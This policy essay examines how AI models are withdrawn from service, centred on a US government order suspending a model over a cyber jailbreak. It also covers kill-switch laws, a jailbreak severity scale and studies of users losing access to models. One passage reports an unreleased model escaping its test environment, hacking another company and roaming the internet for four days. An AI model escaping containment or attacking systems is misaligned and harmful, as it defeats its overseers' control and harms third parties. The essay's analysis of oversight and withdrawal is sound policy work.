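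The June order was written as a restriction on users, and it became a shutdown only because Anthropic could not check their nationality. A developer can use milder restrictions in an emergency only if it has already collected the information those restrictions depend on.

### Preparing the decision

*Deployment corrections* advises developers to settle as much as possible before a withdrawal is needed. They should work out how their models could cause a catastrophe, choose the evidence that would trigger a response, and write a plan that names who does what. They should agree on fallbacks with customers whose work affects people's safety. Any partner that holds the weights should agree to carry out the developer's decisions. Such an agreement would have helped Anthropic when it had to ask AWS to revoke access to Fable 5.

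One suggested trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would call an emergency meeting, then restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else back to the previous generation until engineers had fixed the problem.

The plan must also specify who can order a withdrawal. A filter can automatically block a pathogen design, which would reach the user before a person could review it. Broader decisions need human judgment, and the company can choose how many employees may make them. At Toyota, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon has given customer service staff a similar power to remove a faulty product from sale. Giving many employees this power allows faster action but leads to more mistaken shutdowns, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that choice to each company.

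They expect companies to hesitate anyway. A shutdown breaks customers' products, so the developer loses revenue and reputation, and it may breach contracts that promise a minimum level of service. A cautious company also loses customers to less cautious rivals, and withdrawing a model may do little for safety if an open-weight model soon has the same abilities. Microsoft removed its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either. The report predicted in 2023 that developers would become less willing to pull models as more products came to depend on them.

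Anthropic refused to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, which fits that prediction. But the company also thought the finding was minor, so it is hard to say how much commercial pressure mattered.

Developers can reduce some of these costs by writing contracts that let them restrict a model and by compensating customers. The report also suggests a mutual insurance fund, like those that shipowners run, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to pull a model. The fund would not bring back customers who had moved to a competitor.

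### What developers have promised

The leading developers have all published safety frameworks. Several of them belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes what these frameworks have in common. The developer identifies severe risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. These steps give a company clearer guidance on what to do before a release than on what to do when a released model turns out to be unsafe.

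The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. When it is unclear who has authority, staff who find a problem may spend the first hours finding out who can act on it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework fairly clearly assigns the decision to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee.

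In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic made an unusually direct promise to take a model out of service and replace it with a less capable one if the model crossed a danger threshold and the company could not protect it adequately. Version 3.0, from February 2026, loosened several of the policy's commitments, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse changes in that version.

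### Grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments could discuss one without first arguing about what the word "serious" means. Anthropic drafted it with partners in Project Glasswing and calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

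- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different attacks the same technique helps with. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero.

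The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level. They can then raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have rated highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, since every scanner detects Log4Shell.

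The technique in Amazon's report would also rate close to zero if weaker models could match it, as Anthropic says, so the scale supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable because attackers will use whatever is easiest. But the result depends on which tools the assessor chooses and whether the reported tasks show the most the jailbreak can do. Officials who thought the technique could do more would have scored it higher, but a shared scale would at least have shown where they and Anthropic differed.

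The scale also does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing anything. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. These mitigations could mean a suspension or just a new filter.

CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would run a standing process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on other companies' models. The four axes for assessing a jailbreak are similar to Anthropic's, but they also cover whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. The response would be proportionate to the risk, ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.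 In June, the government chose to cut off public access before anyone outside the two sides had settled how severe the jailbreak was.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

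### Who else can act

| Who | Means | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Changes its own settings | Copies that other companies run |
| Cloud host | Stops serving the model or closes the developer's account | The model on other hosts |
| App store | Removes the app | Installed apps, the website and the API |
| Court | Orders a company to stop | Whatever the order does not cover |
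| Regulator | Orders or fines the company under a particular law | Service in other countries |
| National security authority | Requires a licence or bans a supplier | Whatever the rule does not cover |

Only the first two can switch off a hosted model themselves. App stores have much less control. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chat app became unavailable in South Korea's app stores while the privacy regulator examined it, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked.

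The others work by giving a company a reason to act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority had no control over OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority acted under privacy law and did not need any power over AI models to bring about the withdrawal.

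O'Brien and colleagues see cloud hosts as a second line of defence, because most large models run in their data centres, including open-weight models that customers have installed. A host can check who is renting thousands of chips and shut down a harmful service whose operator nobody else can identify. The report recommends a telephone line between hosts and law enforcement for this purpose. Hosts could help only with models in large data centres, since they cannot shut down a privately run server elsewhere.

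### The legal basis of the June order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately notify one company of a new licence requirement. The letter's main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any foreign person.

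"Transfer (in-country)" means passing something on within a single foreign country, as Cyber Security News explains. The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so a German living in Ohio with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had known her status.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking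 abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

The larger doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate remote access. This suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

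The government could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. That is also possible with enough work, but the deemed export rules don't cover the runnable version. The distillation argument would also apply better to a customer who sends millions of prompts than to one who wants help editing a letter.

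The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also suggested that individual answers could be controlled technology if someone needs them to make a controlled item. That might cover working attack code. But in its letter, the department named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order overturned. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order. The provider complied without waiting for a ruling because the penalties applied at once and a lawsuit takes weeks. A company facing the same choice would probably do the same.

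Officials decided quickly partly because few of them had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Asked who had done so, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later found the safeguards very strong, and the government has not published an assessment that would resolve the difference.

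An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the arrangement. That makes it less voluntary than it sounds. According to Mayer Brown, on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no order required it.

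### Recall and withdrawal in European law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a "recall" and a "withdrawal", which people elsewhere tend to treat as the same. A recall means getting an AI system back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A withdrawal means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a chatbot that hospitals were already using would be a recall, while stopping a distributor from offering it to new hospitals would be a withdrawal. The suspension of Fable 5 would have been both, because existing customers lost the model and new ones could not get it.

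These definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products. The European Commission oversees the general-purpose models behind them under separate rules in the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

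Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, after the United States had acted on Fable 5. Those powers would not have helped European customers anyway, because the Act does not let the Commission make a provider keep a model available, though the Commission can press a provider to withdraw one.

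### State laws and the AI Kill Switch Act

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, to describe the conditions for doing so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement would have covered training and any models, including modified versions, that the developer controlled. It excluded copies that other people had downloaded, because developers could not have shut those down. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down a customer's models.

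Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or give any official the power to order a shutdown.

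New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours but likewise contains no shutdown power. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Under either state's law, officials might first learn about a dangerous model while it was still running or days after its developer had switched it off.

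In July 2026 Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop that opposes the bill, the act would let the federal cybersecurity agency CISA order leading developers to build in the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company.

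*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the model roamed the internet unchecked for four days. This is a strong argument for better monitoring but a weaker one for a new kill switch, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped a model on its own machines as soon as it understood what was happening. A legal duty might still help by making companies test their controls and decide in advance who may use them.

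### Whose decision it should be

Advocates of a reliable kill switch point out that developers cannot foresee everything a model will do and that a company may delay a costly shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep control over access to their models and that policymakers look into requiring such control for dangerous models.

For people outside the United States, the same control means that foreign officials can take away a tool they rely on. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), published two days after the order, observed that one government had removed a commercial product from every foreign user at a few hours' notice. A domestic quarrel in Washington would be enough for this to happen again, even without any hostility towards Britain. Britain has announced a £500 million fund for "sovereign AI", but the firm noted that no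 British model could compete with Fable 5.

In its statement on the night of the suspension, Anthropic wrote that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It thought the June order met none of these conditions. Rozenshtein similarly contrasts the "standardless" letter with the protections against favouritism that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for earlier that month.

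A policy paper that Anthropic (2026) published in June describes an agency that could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict one already in use. The agency could act only for listed failings, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have to treat models with equal capabilities alike. One option would require the agency to go to court. In an emergency, a temporary order would be available, but it would lapse unless a judge upheld it.

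These rules would probably have prevented the June order, because no independent evaluation had found Fable 5 that dangerous. They might also delay a justified order, because an evaluator may need weeks to confirm a danger that emerges soon after release. Officials believed Fable 5 had proved dangerous within three days. The temporary order is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and the agency should be able to obtain one within hours on incomplete evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting a regulator's discretion over its products, though that alone doesn't make the limits wrong.

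Fair procedure in Washington would not satisfy everyone who objected to the order, and neither would moving the servers.

| Remedy | Worry it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A US statute with evidence and court review | An arbitrary or mistaken order | A lawful US order still cuts off foreign users |
| Servers in Europe, run by an American company | Where customers' data are kept | The company must still obey US orders |
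| Weights held by a European host | Someone in America switching the model off remotely | Dependence on the developer for new versions, and legal risk for the host |
| A model developed in Europe | US control over the model itself | Weaker performance for now, and European authorities can order it off |

If a German hospital lost its model after a careful hearing in an American court, it would be no better off that evening than if it had lost the model through a private letter. But the hearing might give it some warning, and it could be more confident that the reason was real.

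Local servers protect customers against a withdrawal much less than they might expect. Anthropic's request to AWS in June covered the European regions too. The model's availability depended on which government could give orders to the companies involved, although server location still matters for privacy law and speed.

A European host with its own copy of the weights could physically keep the model running. But the June order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so the host might break American law by continuing to offer the model, and could lose its American suppliers. This arrangement also weakens the protection that the first group wants, because Anthropic could only ask the host to stop the model if it proved dangerous. The host and European regulators would need their own emergency procedure, including someone who could order a shutdown at night.

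A model developed in Europe would not depend on an American developer or licence, though it would probably still depend on American chips. Developing one also costs far more than changing a contract, and customers would have to accept weaker models until European developers caught up. Governments might reasonably start with the few services that cannot stop, such as emergency dispatch, where reliable access to an adequate model matters more than having the best one. For most other work, a business that can switch between suppliers in different countries gets much of the same protection for less money.

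## What withdrawal does to those who depend on a model

A provider can withdraw a hosted model without any action from its customers, so they have no chance to refuse or delay. A company whose payroll software sends requests to the model cannot put off the withdrawal until the payroll has run, as a server's owner could with a risky patch.

Switching off a model takes the same change of setting whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, but the disruption to users grows with their number and with how much they have built on the model. A provider can therefore become more reluctant every year to use a switch that works perfectly.

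People also lose access to models for more ordinary reasons, such as outages. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints from US users. Four major AI apps together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. Outages and bans let researchers observe what people do when a model disappears.

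### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers had an early opportunity to measure the effects of withdrawal in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 software developers who used the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured how Italian developers' output changed after the ban and subtracted the change among developers in Austria and France over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally.

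The main measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one on about 2.4% of days. In the first two business days after the ban, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. Over the next three business days, the difference almost disappeared.

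The estimate is very imprecise because releases are rare, and the fall could be anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths within its margin of error. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear change in the developers' total activity, and no effect on those who listed no organisation. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), notes that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available, so Italian developers had not lost all AI help. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that the follow-up found no change in experienced developers' overall output.

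Italians also looked for ways around the block. Searches for virtual private networks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that developers released less because they spent those two days regaining access to ChatGPT. These workarounds were possible because OpenAI was still running the model elsewhere. When a provider withdraws a model worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, a virtual private network does not restore access, and users have to find a different model.

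### Outages and trading

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT's outages to test whether investors relied on it. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was about 10% below average. The drop came about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news.

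Cheng and colleagues found larger falls in trading among professional investors than among individuals, but individuals relied on ChatGPT too. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared people's trades with an AI's assessment of market sentiment. Individual investors' trades began to follow that assessment soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages.

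A newer study separates people who use AI to build something from people who need it to keep that thing running. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages at 30 providers and compared it with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both when a trader installs a new trading program and when the program trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders installing new programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was low again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already installed continued most kinds of trading as usual. Sales of troubled borrowers' collateral were below normal during outages, but Wu could not establish why.

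The traders' programs make decisions in milliseconds, too fast to consult a hosted model, so an outage delays only work on the next program. A shop whose chatbot sends every customer's question to a model is much worse off, because its service stops with the first failed request.

People can also keep some of what they have learned from a model. Wenbin Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months still worked at their faster pace when it went down.

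### The Fable 5 suspension as an experiment

The June 2026 suspension gave researchers a longer interruption to study. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, that were accepted within a week. Claude's coding tool can name the model in these requests, so Hua could see who had switched.

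While Fable 5 was available, 82% of its users' pull requests named it. During the suspension, under 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. But the developers' work barely changed. Having Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch and 5.0 during the suspension. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it.

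This is good evidence that the suspension did little harm to routine programming. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because the developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves in a sample that Hua checked. More than nine in ten pull requests already succeeded before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to show an advantage. Hua suspects that developers mostly use AI for tasks that the older model can already do.

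Some people lost a capability that Opus 4.8 could not replace. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the suspension stopped its writer's development project, which Fable 5 was handling well and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did much less accurately. Such cases may not show up in an average over hundreds of developers.

Fable 5's users also had only three days to come to depend on it. They would have had far more to rebuild if Anthropic had withdrawn every Claude model, or withdrawn Fable 5 after a year.

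### What short interruptions cannot show

People can get through a short interruption by postponing work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some put off tasks until the study ended. Others lowered their standards, worked overtime or gave up on a task. One student said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

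They knew when they would get the models back, but users of a withdrawn model often don't. A translator who loses her tools for two days can catch up at the weekend, but after two months she has missed deadlines and perhaps lost clients. Measurements from the first two days would miss most of that loss.

A longer interruption can also do less damage per day than a short one, because people adapt. Some participants asked colleagues for help and found it more useful than the model's. Several felt they understood their work better. Over two months, a company could retrain staff or install another system. So it would be a mistake to estimate the loss from a two-month outage by scaling up the hourly loss from a two-hour one.

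Share prices give a rough indication of longer-term effects, since investors try to estimate future losses as well as current ones. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that during Italy's ban, the shares of firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. That effect is large compared with a two-day dip in software releases, but investors may have feared a much longer ban than actually occurred, and may have overreacted.

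### The removal of GPT-4o

Some users depend on a model in ways that studies of output cannot measure. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Many also objected to being unable to choose their model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights.

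OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, so two weeks' notice had not settled the dispute. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives.

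These figures do not represent ChatGPT's users in general, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. But the figures do show that a model with better test scores can be a poor replacement for some people.

People who moved to the API could keep the version they knew only temporarily. The API offered the later version of GPT-4o as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name whose underlying version could change, and OpenAI removed that name four days after the retirement. According to Yiwen Wu, OpenAI never gave the later version a fixed name. The newest version that customers could still request dated from November 2024.

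OpenAI had its own reasons to move users to GPT-5, and counted a drop in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the model's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning is reasonable, since the quality that makes a model risky for some people may also make it the hardest to switch off. But it does not address the complaints of people who lost a tool they used for work, and a provider that treats every complaint as a symptom of attachment will overlook them.

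### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of War gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why the department needed months even though swapping models on a classified network takes minutes. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude there, called the swap itself simple.

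Before the Pentagon can replace Claude, the new model has to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. Staff also have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that uses it. This was a fairly easy case, because the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to weapons.

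Users also have to change their habits. Someone who has worked with Claude for months knows which answers to double-check, but Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes after moving to a replacement that makes different ones. The risk is greatest for the most skilled users, because they have built the most elaborate procedures around the old model.

The department could spread this work over six months because it and its contractors controlled the copies. Anthropic's commercial customers had to do the same kinds of work when they lost Fable 5, but they had no time to do it beforehand.

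### Why changing the model's name is not enough

A company may be able to switch to a new model by changing one line of code, but its instructions to the model, the programs that read the model's answers and its quality tests may all be suited to the old one.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Eleven models passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing, cost and location. Two could not reliably produce answers in the format that Verint's software reads, and others were too slow or not clearly as accurate as Haiku. Verint chose two of the remaining five, because the cheaper one covered every region but could not process files.

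Verint used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade the answers in its tests, and compared the model's grades with those of human assessors. On Verint's own documents, the best grading method accepted about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also 38% of those they judged wrong. The researchers had to correct for these errors before they could compare models. If a provider withdraws the grading model, a customer has to repeat this work before it can trust its tests again.

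Verint had less trouble with its prompts, the written instructions that a company sends with each request. The prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked surprisingly well on other models, and rewriting it brought no clear improvement. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a harder move, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, in which prompts grew from a few lines to a page. In *APO-DD* (2026), some instructions tuned for one small model made another perform worse than the untuned versions did. A company can't tell in advance how well its prompts will work on a new model, so it has to test them.

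### Ways to keep working

Verint's models are retired about once a year, and with enough notice the company can choose a successor calmly. Research on ordinary software, reviewed by Yiwen Wu, recommends that a provider mark a function as outdated before removing it and tell customers what to use instead. But if a provider gives notice of an urgent safety withdrawal, it also gives attackers time to use the model.

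A business can use a program called a router to send requests to a second provider's model when the first one fails. As ServeTheHome points out, a router is little use if only one model can do the job. The business has to prepare prompts for both models and test both again whenever either changes. It also needs an account with the second provider whose limits are high enough for its full traffic. Sending that provider a small share of real requests every day can reveal problems early.

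A router can also create a legal problem. During the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break export rules if its systems automatically sent foreign employees' requests to a restricted model. The government lifted its controls before Fable 5 returned, but the firm also warned about any later model that officials judge a national security concern. A business with such a model in its router would need to know who might use it.

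An open-weight model downloaded to a company's own machines keeps running whatever the provider does. But it will usually be weaker than the hosted model it replaces, and the company has to pay for hardware that may sit idle most of the year. If that hardware can handle only a tenth of normal traffic, managers have to decide beforehand which tenth matters most. A hospital might keep translation for emergency patients and have staff write letters without a model.

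A contract can entitle customers to notice, refunds or help moving to another model, but it cannot require a provider to break the law, so no contract would have kept Fable 5 running on the night of 12 June. Refunds also tend to be small compared with the loss. A shop that pays $200 a month for its chatbot may lose thousands of dollars in sales while the chatbot is down.

### When two providers fail together

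A second provider helps only if it is still working when the first one stops. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both run on the same cloud host, and the host's faults cause half of each provider's downtime. The host then takes both down at once 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The business is without a model for about 50 times as long as before, even though each provider is just as reliable.

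The two providers may also answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an order that suspends both for 19 days.

| What the two providers share | Average time with neither model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 minutes a year |
| A cloud host | 44 hours a year |
| A cloud host and a government | 53 hours a year |

The last average is misleading because it spreads the effect of a rare order evenly, at nine hours a year. The business would typically go for decades without an order and then lose both models for almost three weeks, a risk that an ordinary reliability record would not show.

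Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer paying for both could have lost access to both. Buying two products from one company gives even less protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chat service, coding tool and API all had trouble at once on 25 July, in the company's fourth incident in four days.

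Two providers that share no equipment can still fail together if one goes down and its customers all move to the other and overload it. The errors on Opus 4.8 an hour after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 may have been a small example. A business can ask a provider where its servers are and which government it answers to, but can't easily find out how many other customers have chosen the same backup.

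### Moving to a model with the same hazard

Easy switching between models protects customers, but it can also defeat the purpose of a safety withdrawal. If a provider withdraws a model because it helps people break into computers, and those people move to another model that helps them just as well, the withdrawal wastes honest users' time without making anyone safer.

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers use a model and 5% of them succeed. The provider withdraws it, and all of them move to a rival model, where 4% succeed. Successful attacks fall from 50 to 40. If only 0.5% succeed with the rival model, successful attacks fall to 5. The benefit of the withdrawal depends almost entirely on how dangerous the next-best model is, and on whether attackers can get access to it as easily as everyone else.

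Anthropic used this argument against the June order, pointing to GPT-5.5 and other available models. The argument would fail for an attack that only Fable 5 could carry out. Hua's results do not show whether such attacks exist, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may both be able to do routine programming even if only one of them could carry out a difficult attack.

The objection also fails when only one model has the fault. If a model gives wrong drug doses and competing models don't, a hospital that switches at once is safer, and the provider can withdraw the faulty model with less hesitation because its customers have an alternative. The competing models still need checking, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

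A router that receives only an error message will resend a request to write attack code to a second provider, just as it would a request to translate a menu. Providers could state in the error message that they have withdrawn the model for safety and which kinds of task are affected. A customer's router could then hold those tasks for a person to review and send the rest to the second provider. Attackers would ignore the message, so other providers would have to test their own models for the same weakness.
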